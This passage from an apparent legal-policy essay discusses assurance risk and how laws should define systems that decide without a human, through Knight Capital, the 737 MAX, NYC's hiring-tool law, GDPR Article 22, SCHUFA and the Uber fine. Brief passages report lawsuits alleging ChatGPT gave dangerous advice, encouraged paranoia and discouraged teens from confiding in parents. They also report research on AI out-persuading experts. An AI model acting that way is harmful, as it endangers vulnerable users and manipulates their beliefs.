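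Knight's senior staff saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no automated control enforced it. The main risk monitor sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching it had to know them already. It also lagged and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy.

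Technicians looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because those servers still had Power Peg, and further orders now activated it there too. The technicians could change the system but did not understand it well enough to know which change would help.

Knight noticed something strange almost at once, but it seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes finding out what the problem was. The formula's "hours to detect" therefore has to include the time people need to understand a problem well enough to act on it, even if they don't understand it completely. The SEC thought that Knight needed clear guidance on when its technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, which they could have done without knowing about Power Peg. Since disconnecting was apparently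 possible all along, it is doubtful whether Knight lost control in Scherer's sense, although it did in the sense used by Chin and colleagues.

The SEC (2013) announced in *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The market access rule requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets.

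The router was ordinary software that followed instructions written by people, so the case shows that assurance risk does not depend on machine learning. A simple program can create this risk if it acts quickly and its operators have lost track of what it contains. According to the SEC, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The case is not evidence that AI is especially dangerous, and because it is extreme, it does not show how often automated trading goes wrong.

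Machine learning could still have made Knight's position worse. Power Peg was a named function in readable code, and the SEC could later explain step by step what had happened. If a trained model had started placing the orders, the technicians would have learned little from reading its code, because what a model does depends largely on numbers set during training.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Knight's staff knew that they had a router, but the pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 did not know about the system that was pushing their aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added the system, called MCAS, to adjust the aircraft's handling in certain conditions, but had not described it in the pilots' manual. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed it down while the crew pulled it up. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019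 after a similar sensor failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The Indonesian crew's main problem was a lack of understanding. The Ethiopian crew knew more, because pilots had received instructions after the first crash. The crew used the switches that cut off the motor MCAS acted through, but then could not move the controls far enough by hand.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, trace the crashes to an earlier stage, when engineers did not deal with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. They say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements, and that the failures have come from requirements that did not cover every danger. So MCAS may have worked as specified. In Ortega and Maini's terms, the gap was between the ideal specification and the design, and poor assurance then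 left the crews unable to make up for it.

The loss formula suits the refund system and Knight's router, where many small errors add up, but it is of little use for MCAS, where a few wrong actions were enough to cause a crash. The crews had only minutes to understand and counter those actions. They also could not disconnect everything, as Knight should have done, because an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. The number of actions per hour is therefore a poor guide to assurance risk. Assessing that risk requires comparing the time people need to intervene with the time they have.

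### Why learned components are harder to assure

Aircraft engineers try to show that a system is safe before it flies, rather than relying on pilots to discover faults in flight. Bloomfield and Rushby set out the traditional process in eight steps. Engineers describe the system's operating environment, state what the system is to do, look for circumstances that could lead to harm, set safety requirements, and check that these deal with all the dangers. They then specify how the system will work, verify that the specification and the finished product meet the requirements, and combine everything into an argument that the whole is safe, called an assurance case.

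In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a failure is acceptably rare if engineers do not expect it to happen in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. No amount of flight testing could directly confirm that. Engineers can justify such confidence largely because they understand how the product works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby argue is seldom feasible for behaviour that a system has learned. People do not know well how a trained model will operate in any particular instance, so it is difficult to specify how it works and to verify that it works safely. CSET makes the same comparison with aircraft and concludes that many machine learning systems may fail in situations that nobody anticipated.

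Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents, add a second difficulty. Their developers cannot describe the environment or look for its dangers, because customers will use the same model in many different products. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that application developers must do this work. In the refund example, the application developer would be the shop or its software supplier, which knows the shop's customers and payment system but has little insight into the model. The model's developer knows more about the model but nothing about the shop, so neither is in a good position to carry out all eight steps.

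Bloomfield and Rushby say the verification methods worked on the 737 MAX, yet two aircraft crashed because people had missed or underestimated a danger. Complete knowledge of a component is therefore not enough for safety. But this does little to justify relying on machine learning, because AI developers also have to identify dangers, and they lack the reliable verification that aircraft engineers can take for granted.

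Complete understanding may not always be necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby write that if a system contains a component that nobody can assure strongly, its designers generally have to add something to compensate. They suggest a guard, a separate and well-understood mechanism that checks the system while it runs. They scorn AI developers who rely on adjusting the model itself, which they liken to a fox guarding the henhouse.

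The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. A guard that stopped the router when the two no longer matched would have worked without any information about Power Peg, and could have reduced both the time to detect and the time to stop to a few seconds. Similarly, the shop could let its model decide on refunds but use a few lines of ordinary code to suspend payments once they exceed €10,000 in an hour.

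A guard of this kind works when checking for the bad outcome is much simpler than making the decision. Adding up payments is easy, but checking whether the system has refused an honest customer is far harder, because the guard would have to recognise honest customers reliably, which is the model's own task. The shop still depends on people to review the cases for such errors.

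## Does acting without a human mark out the systems that need regulation?

Guards, alarms and people who review cases all cost money, so lawmakers have to decide which systems must have them. One possible rule is to require them for every system that can act without a human. This rule is attractive because it targets a cause of harm. It would apply wherever mistakes take effect by themselves, whatever kind of software makes them.

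Another argument concerns responsibility. According to Reed and colleagues, regulation assumes that the people who work for a regulated firm know the risks of its activities and can control them. They cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only if the same party has knowledge and control at the same time. Autonomy weakens both knowledge and control. A bank may be unable to foresee what its AI agent will do, and asking the agent afterwards may reveal little, because a language model's explanation of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer.

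Reed and colleagues add that firms sometimes have reason to avoid knowing what their systems do. Close monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against the firm, while a firm that barely monitors its system can plausibly claim ignorance. A law requiring monitoring of every system that acts alone would remove that choice.

The argument from responsibility is stronger for control than for knowledge, because an opaque model is no easier to understand when it only advises. But a person can still refuse to follow its advice. If that person really exercises judgement, the regulator can question them, even when nobody can explain the model.

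### Six requirements for a legal definition

Schuett tests possible scope criteria against six requirements, which he derives from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. The EU's principle of proportionality, for instance, forbids measures that go further than their objectives require, which counts against overly broad definitions. In the United States, a law violates due process if it is so vague that people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning.

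| A definition should | Basis | Do capabilities meet it, in Schuett's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out cases that need no regulation | Proportionality | No |
| Cover the cases that do need it | Effectiveness | No |
| Make clear whether a particular case falls under it (precision) | Legal certainty, and the US doctrine against vague laws | Yes |
| Make sense to people without expert knowledge (understandability) | The same two principles | Yes |
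| Be easy to apply with the information people usually have (practicability) | Good legislative practice | Yes |
| Accommodate technical progress (flexibility) | Good legislative practice | Yes |

Schuett calls such grades necessarily subjective and gives them to capabilities as a group. His comments mostly concern the ability to move physical objects, which is a property of a machine. The grades may not apply to human involvement in a decision, because that depends on the organisation using the machine.

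### Harmless systems that act alone

Schuett illustrates over-inclusion by noting that vending machines and industrial robots can both manipulate physical objects but pose very different risks. A vending machine also makes automated decisions, since it checks whether a coin is genuine and releases a chocolate bar without an employee. Spam filters, thermostats and traffic lights decide things on their own too. If the self-executive element were the only criterion, it would cover more than most definitions of AI do, because it would include simple programs that follow fixed rules.

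Schuett also compares a virtual assistant that reminds people of their friends' birthdays with one that can buy products. He uses the comparison to explain a separate capability, making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Both assistants may well act without a human choosing the moment, so the self-executive element alone would not distinguish them.

How much a broad scope matters depends on what the law requires. The owner of a vending machine already meets a duty to be able to switch the system off, because the machine has a plug, but it would be absurd to make that owner pay for an independent audit every year. A law with a broad scope should therefore impose only very light duties.

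### Harm from advice

The element also leaves out systems that never act. Schuett judges capabilities to be an under-inclusive basis for regulation because no single capability accounts for all the relevant risks. Chatbots, for example, produce text and the user decides what to do about it, so this element misses the risks they pose.

On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. OpenAI replied that it had already built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do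 so, and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. A later Fortune headline, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), suggests that the suits may concern more than advice.

Those are allegations, but experimental evidence suggests that conversation with an AI can change what people think and do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change participants' opinions on UK policy. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional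 canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The effect on opinions had mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. But fading does not undo what people did straight away, such as donating money. Speed seems to matter for advice as well as action. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

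None of this was harmful in itself, and a charity benefited. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a fraudster could presumably use the same ability.

The element of acting without a human treats the person who makes the final decision as a safeguard. In the online shop, this person is an employee who can protect the customer from a wrong refusal. With a chatbot, it is the user, who is also the person at risk and may be fourteen years old or in despair. Nobody at the company reads the message before it arrives. Calling a chatbot self-executive because it sends its messages alone would make every program that displays a recommendation self-executive too, and no system would count as advisory.

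Leaving out chatbots is a defect only if the law is meant to prevent the harm they do. A law about loss of control can leave out bad advice as long as another law covers it. The eight states are relying on consumer protection laws, which apply to misleading or harmful products whether or not they can act.

### Is the ability to act a yes-or-no matter?

Schuett judges that capabilities meet the requirement of precision because many of them are binary, but the ability to decide without a human is less clear-cut, partly because "ability" has two meanings. It could mean what a system could do once connected to other software. The advisory refund model would then have the ability too, since an engineer might need only an afternoon to connect it. It could also mean what the system can do as currently configured, which is clearer but may change when the settings do. The second meaning is more sensible,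 but it requires the law to bind operators each time they change the settings, as well as developers when they sell the product.

"Without human involvement" also needs defining. It is unclear whether a human is involved when someone misses a chance to object, when a rule approves a whole class of commands, or when a clerk must follow a score. A lawmaker can settle each case with a sentence in the statute, but the law's precision then comes from those sentences rather than from the capability to act without a human.

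The idea of a system acting without a human is easier to understand than the term "self-executive". Most people understand the question of whether a person made a decision, but lawyers already call a treaty "self-executing" when courts can apply it without further legislation. A statute would therefore do better to use a plain phrase such as "decides without a human".

Practicability is more doubtful. Schuett considers capabilities to meet this criterion because some of them already have established legal definitions, but an established definition can still be hard to apply. A customer who receives a refusal cannot see whether anybody read the request. A regulator can ask for the shop's records, but a log of clicks doesn't show whether the employee read it.

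The element seems strongest on flexibility, since it applies as easily to a rule-based program from 1980 as to an AI agent today. But if more products act without a human by default every year, a definition that was narrow when lawmakers wrote it may eventually cover most business software, making the problem of over-inclusion worse.

### The avoidance problem

Any threshold based on human involvement gives firms an easy way to avoid regulation. Suppose a law requires audits of systems that refuse refunds without human involvement, and a shop's system refuses 300 requests a day. Checking each refusal properly, at four minutes each, would take an employee 20 hours. The shop could instead tell the employee to click "approve" on each one, which at two seconds each takes ten minutes. Formally, a human would then decide every case, and the law would no longer apply. Customers would be no better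 protected than before and would lose the benefit of the audit.

The shop does not have to intend this, because an employee may slide into rubber-stamping without anybody noticing.

Lawmakers can respond by counting only meaningful human involvement, as EU data protection regulators do, or by treating an influential score as the decision itself, as the EU's Court of Justice did in its SCHUFA judgment. They can also extend the law to systems that assist human decisions, as New York City tried to do with hiring software, so that a firm gains less by adding a human.

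### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly independent audit of certain hiring and promotion tools for bias by race and sex, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer does at least one of the following:

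- relies solely on the tool's output;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, but the final version was narrower.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students looked for evidence of compliance in autumn 2023. Acting as job seekers, they searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

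The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that the law did not cover theirs. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or is outside its scope. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

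The law's wording makes such disputes hard to settle. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties, because the test depends on how much weight each gives the result. Applicants cannot check that weight.

The scope clause is probably not the only reason for the low numbers. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then decided not to publish the audit. The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. They compared how often a tool selected people from different groups, and all but nine of 386 ratios were above 0.8, the level below which US employment regulators begin to suspect discrimination. Employers with worse results may have feared that publishing them would invite lawsuits.

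More audits appeared later, and Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public reports as of early November 2024. But Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had brought no enforcement action by September 2024 and that some employers had begun to avoid hiring tools altogether.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had checked 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's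 hotline, and three-quarters of them never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Another law firm, WilmerHale, tells businesses in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

The law has been enforced so little that nobody can say how much of its poor record is due to its scope. But *Null Compliance* reports that its researchers knew of no vendor whose tools fully replaced human discretion in hiring, so a law limited to tools that decide alone might have covered almost nothing. The city avoided that by including tools that assist human decisions, but employers apply the resulting test to themselves, and outsiders cannot verify the results.

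### Regulating uses

For decisions about people, use is probably the best single criterion for defining a law's scope. Local Law 144 would have been harder to avoid if it had covered all software that screens applicants, however much weight employers gave it. A bank cannot escape a law on lending software by having an employee click to approve each decision, and applicants know that they are applying for a loan even if they know nothing about the software. Schuett thinks that defining scope by application, unlike defining it by capability, avoids over-inclusion, and that it also meets his criteria of precision, understandability and practicability.

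Regulating AI by application works less well for risks that do not belong to one use. Schuett considers this approach under-inclusive because systems with the same purpose can pose different risks, and he expects new applications to emerge that a list would not contain. AI agents add to the difficulty because an agent that both answers e-mails and pays invoices has no single use that a law could name.

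### Regulating harmful conduct

The legal scholars Casey and Lemley would rather regulate what machines do. In a 2019 article that Schuett quotes, they argue that the law needs "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior", not rules that decide whether a car is a robot. Such rules do not require a definition of AI or autonomy. They treat a person and a machine alike if both do the same damage, so a firm gains nothing by adding a nominal human.

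Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that it had not discriminated unlawfully because no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence and held that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result.

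But the applicants had already suffered serious and lasting harm by then. Conduct rules work best when harm is easy to recognise and possible to repair, and a penalty does not help the passengers of a crashed aircraft. Lawmakers can require precautions in advance, as the market access rule that the SEC enforced against Knight Capital did without mentioning AI. But they then need a scope definition that says who must take the precautions. In that rule, it was brokers with access to a market.

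Reed and colleagues also doubt that duties to achieve an outcome are as strict in practice as they look. Regulators publish guidance, and under their enforcement policies they often treat firms that followed it more leniently. This makes the duty closer to one of due diligence, which again depends on what precautions a firm should have taken with a system it could not fully predict.

### Regulating the most capable models

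A law could also apply to the most advanced AI models, whatever people do with them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight of developers, because the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and moving towards more specific rules over time.

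The best argument for this criterion is that some dangerous abilities exist before anybody connects a model to anything. A model that can out-argue expert debaters can do so in an ordinary chat window. The developer's duties would apply at that stage, and a shop that used the model could not remove them by adding an employee to the process. But the criterion would miss Knight's router, the system that made a Boeing 737 MAX dive, and Robodebt, none of which involved an advanced model. It is also relative, so a model could leave the category when better ones appeared, even if it was as dangerous as before and ran in far more products.

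Schuett both proposed the self-executive element and led the work on frontier AI. These positions are consistent if each law starts from the risk it is supposed to reduce. Rules for frontier AI address what a few models might make possible, while the self-executive element concerns what happens when decisions take effect without human involvement.

### A combined definition

Schuett proposes combining criteria to address the failings of single ones. One of his example combinations would cover facial recognition systems that are based on supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and that the police use for law enforcement. He thought the European Commission could have made its AI Act proposal more precise and less over-inclusive by adding capabilities to its lists of techniques and uses.

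Combining elements has a cost, however. Because each condition joined with "and" narrows the scope, it can never cure under-inclusion, and it gives firms one more condition to avoid. Alternatives joined with "or" bring systems back in. A definition for systems that act probably needs both, for example:

> This chapter applies to any automated system that a business or public authority operates and that
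>
> (a) makes decisions that can take effect without a person considering them; and
>
> (b) can thereby seriously affect a person's legal rights, finances, health or safety, or cause serious loss before its operator could stop it.
>
> A person has considered a decision only if they had the information, competence, time and authority to change it. The operator must keep records that show this.

Condition (a) is the self-executive element, but it depends on whether a decision takes effect, not on whether software or a clerk carries it out. The first half of (b) adapts Schuett's element of legal or similarly significant effects, and the second half covers systems that act faster than people can respond. The definition does not mention AI. It sets the scope of only one chapter, so the rest of the law could apply more widely.

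An ordinary spam filter meets condition (a), because no one reviews a message before the filter moves it. It would normally fail condition (b), since the owner can still find a misplaced message in the junk folder. A filter that permanently deleted a court's messages would be a harder case.

Suppose a hiring tool ranks 500 applicants, and the recruiter reads the top 20 applications and rejects the other 480 with one click. A human has formally made every decision, but nobody has considered the 480, so the chapter covers the tool. Extra clicks would not change this. If the recruiter read all 500 applications and had the authority to depart from the ranking, the employer could show this in its records and the chapter would not apply, even though the ranking might still have influenced the recruiter.

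Knight's router is also covered, because it sent orders that nobody had considered and could lose money faster than staff could stop it. Knight could have worked this out without knowing about its old code, since a program able to make more than a thousand trades a second can do great damage before anybody works out how to stop it. Without the second half of (b), the router might not have been covered, because its decisions were about how to split orders and not about anyone's rights.

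A chatbot that only gives advice still falls outside the definition. A lawmaker could add a third condition to include it, but the duties would not suit it well. A limit on actions per hour, or an alarm when refusals double, would do little to protect a teenager who receives dangerous advice.

The draft is less precise than a simple test of whether a human took part. Operators will disagree about what counts as "serious" and whether a tired employee really "considered" a case, and regulators or courts will have to settle some of these disputes. Going back to the simple test would avoid most of them, but the shop could then escape the law with ten minutes of clicking a day.

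## How do data protection and AI laws treat decisions made without a human?

For almost fifty years, lawmakers in Europe have restricted decisions made without a human. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of January 1978 that barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 extended the restriction to decisions in general, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, continues it. Article 22 is the nearest law in force to one based on Schuett's element, so courts and regulators have already had to answer some of the questions that his definition leaves open.

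### Article 22, element by element

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing expressly includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as how likely they are to repay a loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the article applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

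The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly, relying on the regulation's preamble, which says a decision "may include a measure". The shop's refund system presumably makes a decision when it closes a request without paying, even if it never sends a letter.

The word "solely" could have made the article easy to avoid, since a firm might only need to add an employee who clicks. The Article 29 Working Party closed off that route in its guidelines. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a machine's profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. On this reading, two-second approvals do not take the shop's refusals outside Article 22. Nor does a ten-minute chance to object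 to refusals that nobody opens. (Whether reviewers who do have time and authority catch the machine's mistakes is a separate, empirical question.)

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, for instance by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Automatically refusing a refund to which a customer is legally entitled arguably has a legal effect, but refusing a €5 goodwill voucher almost certainly does not. Rijo notes that most online advertising falls outside the article because its effects are not serious enough, although software chooses nearly every advertisement without a human.

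Article 22 is also narrower than Schuett's element because it protects only individuals and covers only the processing of their data. It would not have applied to Knight Capital's router, which decided how to split share orders, and it would not apply to an AI agent that mistakenly deletes a company's accounts. But Article 22 does not require automated execution. If software has effectively refused a refund, it does not matter whether the software or a clerk sends the letter.

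### Exceptions, safeguards and explanations

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if nobody has objected. The prohibition has three exceptions. A firm may make a solely automated decision if

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards; or
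- the person has given explicit consent.

The shop would probably rely on its contract with the customer, but the automated decision must be "necessary" for that contract, which is a strict test. The Working Party considers a decision not necessary if the firm has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal, although it accepts that a very large volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. A shop with 5,000 refund requests a day would therefore have a better argument than a shop with ten, which would struggle to explain why no employee could read them.

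Where a firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to the CJEU, a law that authorises automated decisions must provide for the same rights. A firm can base automated decisions on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and it must again provide safeguards.

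These safeguards apply only after the system has made a decision. A customer whose refund the system lawfully refused can ask for a human to intervene, but the refusal stands in the meantime. Article 22 therefore permits self-executive systems in some circumstances, provided there is a way to correct individual mistakes. It doesn't directly require anyone to watch for the sudden jump in refusals that a changed tracking number might cause.

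Schuett also cites the duties to inform in Articles 13 to 15. Article 13 applies when a firm collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks what the firm holds. In each case the firm must disclose that it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and expected consequences for the person.

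Firms have often answered such requests vaguely and called the rest a trade secret. In February 2025 the CJEU limited this in another credit case, C-203/22, which began when an Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. As Rijo summarises the ruling, a firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to the competent authority or court. An Austrian court then gave the credit agency four weeks to comply.

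The duty to explain is also relevant to assurance, because a firm cannot explain the logic of a system that nobody there understands. But the firm can meet the duty by describing how the system normally reaches its decisions, and the shop's staff would not learn from that description that the system had started to go wrong.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates scores, such as the probability that someone will repay a loan, on the assumption that people with similar characteristics behave similarly. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its general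 method for calculating scores, but it kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

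The CJEU held in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Article 22 has three conditions. The court read the first, a "decision", broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The second was met because the calculation was automated profiling. The third requires a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and the Wiesbaden court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low.

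The court supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would leave a gap in protection. If the score were only preparation and the lender's refusal the only decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation under Article 15(1)(h), because it would not have made an automated decision. The lender might owe her one but generally could not provide it, because it does not know how SCHUFA arrives at its scores. OQ would then have a right to an explanation that she could not enforce against either company. The judgment instead places the duty on SCHUFA, which knows how the score was produced. This partly answers Fraser and Suzor's concern that accountability requires the same party to have both knowledge and control, though the lender still has the formal power to approve the application.

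Producing such a score is therefore forbidden unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court thought a German statute on scoring might authorise this, but had serious doubts because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

The SCHUFA judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. If the clerk who must refuse every request scoring below 40 received the score of 37 from an outside company, that company would probably have made the decision, even though the clerk signed it. The judgment also complicates the Working Party's example of bank staff who consult a credit score but still weigh the case properly. Their decision on the mortgage is not solely automated, but if they draw strongly on the score, the agency that produced it may have made an automated decision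 of its own.

The test is weak because a scoring company's duties depend on what its customers do. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that follows it mechanically but only as information at a bank that treats it as one factor among ten, and the scoring company may not know how each bank uses it. New York City's hiring law has the same problem, because it depends on the weight that each employer gives to a tool's output. The test was easy to apply when a low score led to refusal in "almost all cases", but it is much less clear what a court should do if the figure were, say, 60%.

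### The Uber fine

Authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to several scoring systems. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions an Austrian ruling against automated credit scores in September 2025 and a Berlin court's decision in August 2026 to uphold an order against a solar company for running automated credit checks before visiting customers. The largest case by far involves drivers who lost access to their work.

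A group of 171 French Uber drivers turned to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority led the investigation. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated August 17, 2026, which became public four days later.

*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary the EDPB posted in October, describes a case about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily if it suspected fraud or if customers' ratings were too low, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports for Reuters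 that the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours to increase the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

Uber and the Dutch authority disagree about how much human review took place. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in decisions to deactivate accounts for suspected fraud and for low ratings. Uber told Reuters that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said that the authority had examined policies the company abandoned years ago, and that drivers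 can appeal if they think Uber has made a mistake.

For permanent deactivations, this is a factual dispute that the courts may have to resolve. Uber's points about the temporary ones seem weaker. The length of the suspensions is relevant to how seriously they affected drivers, but not to who decided. Article 22 requires a chance to appeal as a safeguard when an exception already permits an automated decision, but that chance does not make the decision a human one. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". On the ten-level scale of automation, she was objecting to a system at level 7 or above, which acts first and leaves people to put things right later.

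Appeals also help only those who know about them. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch authority, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they can insist on human intervention when software makes a decision about them. Under the authority's March 2025 draft guidance on meaningful intervention, reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when there is reason to.

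Uber calls the fine disproportionate, arguing in part that few drivers were affected. It told Reuters that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of the total number of drivers affected. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, below the GDPR's ceiling of 4% of worldwide turnover.

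Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Large GDPR fines are often reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced by then had been annulled by courts or were being contested by companies. The decision shows how a leading regulator interprets Article 22, but the courts may interpret it differently.

The published findings do not depend on whether Uber's software was AI. They would also apply to a program that compares a driver's average rating with a fixed threshold, much like the speed cameras in the Working Party's example.

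### The proposal to amend Article 22

Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to PPC Land, the proposal would replace the right Article 22 grants individuals with a list of conditions under which firms may make solely automated decisions. The text would also state that firms can make such decisions even if a human could have made them.

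Rijo presents this as an attempt to undo the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition, but the change of form may matter less than that suggests, because a rule that permits automated decisions only in listed cases still forbids them in all others. The sentence about human alternatives looks more important because it would remove most of the Working Party's strict test of necessity. The shop with ten requests a day could then automate its refusals without showing that its staff lacked the time to read the requests. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under such a text. That is plausible for the deactivations, since Uber could have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers required them. The text would not obviously have changed the finding that Uber told drivers too little.

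The Commission can make this change only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, both agree.

Governments in the Council began with the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated February 20. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that this draft appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22, and welcomes this. Another compromise text followed in April, accompanied by the Council's note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), and the Council agreed its position only on October 21, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The February draft therefore indicates which way governments were leaning on Article 22, but does not prove what they finally agreed. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating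 stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council will keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, another point on which the February draft departed from the Commission.

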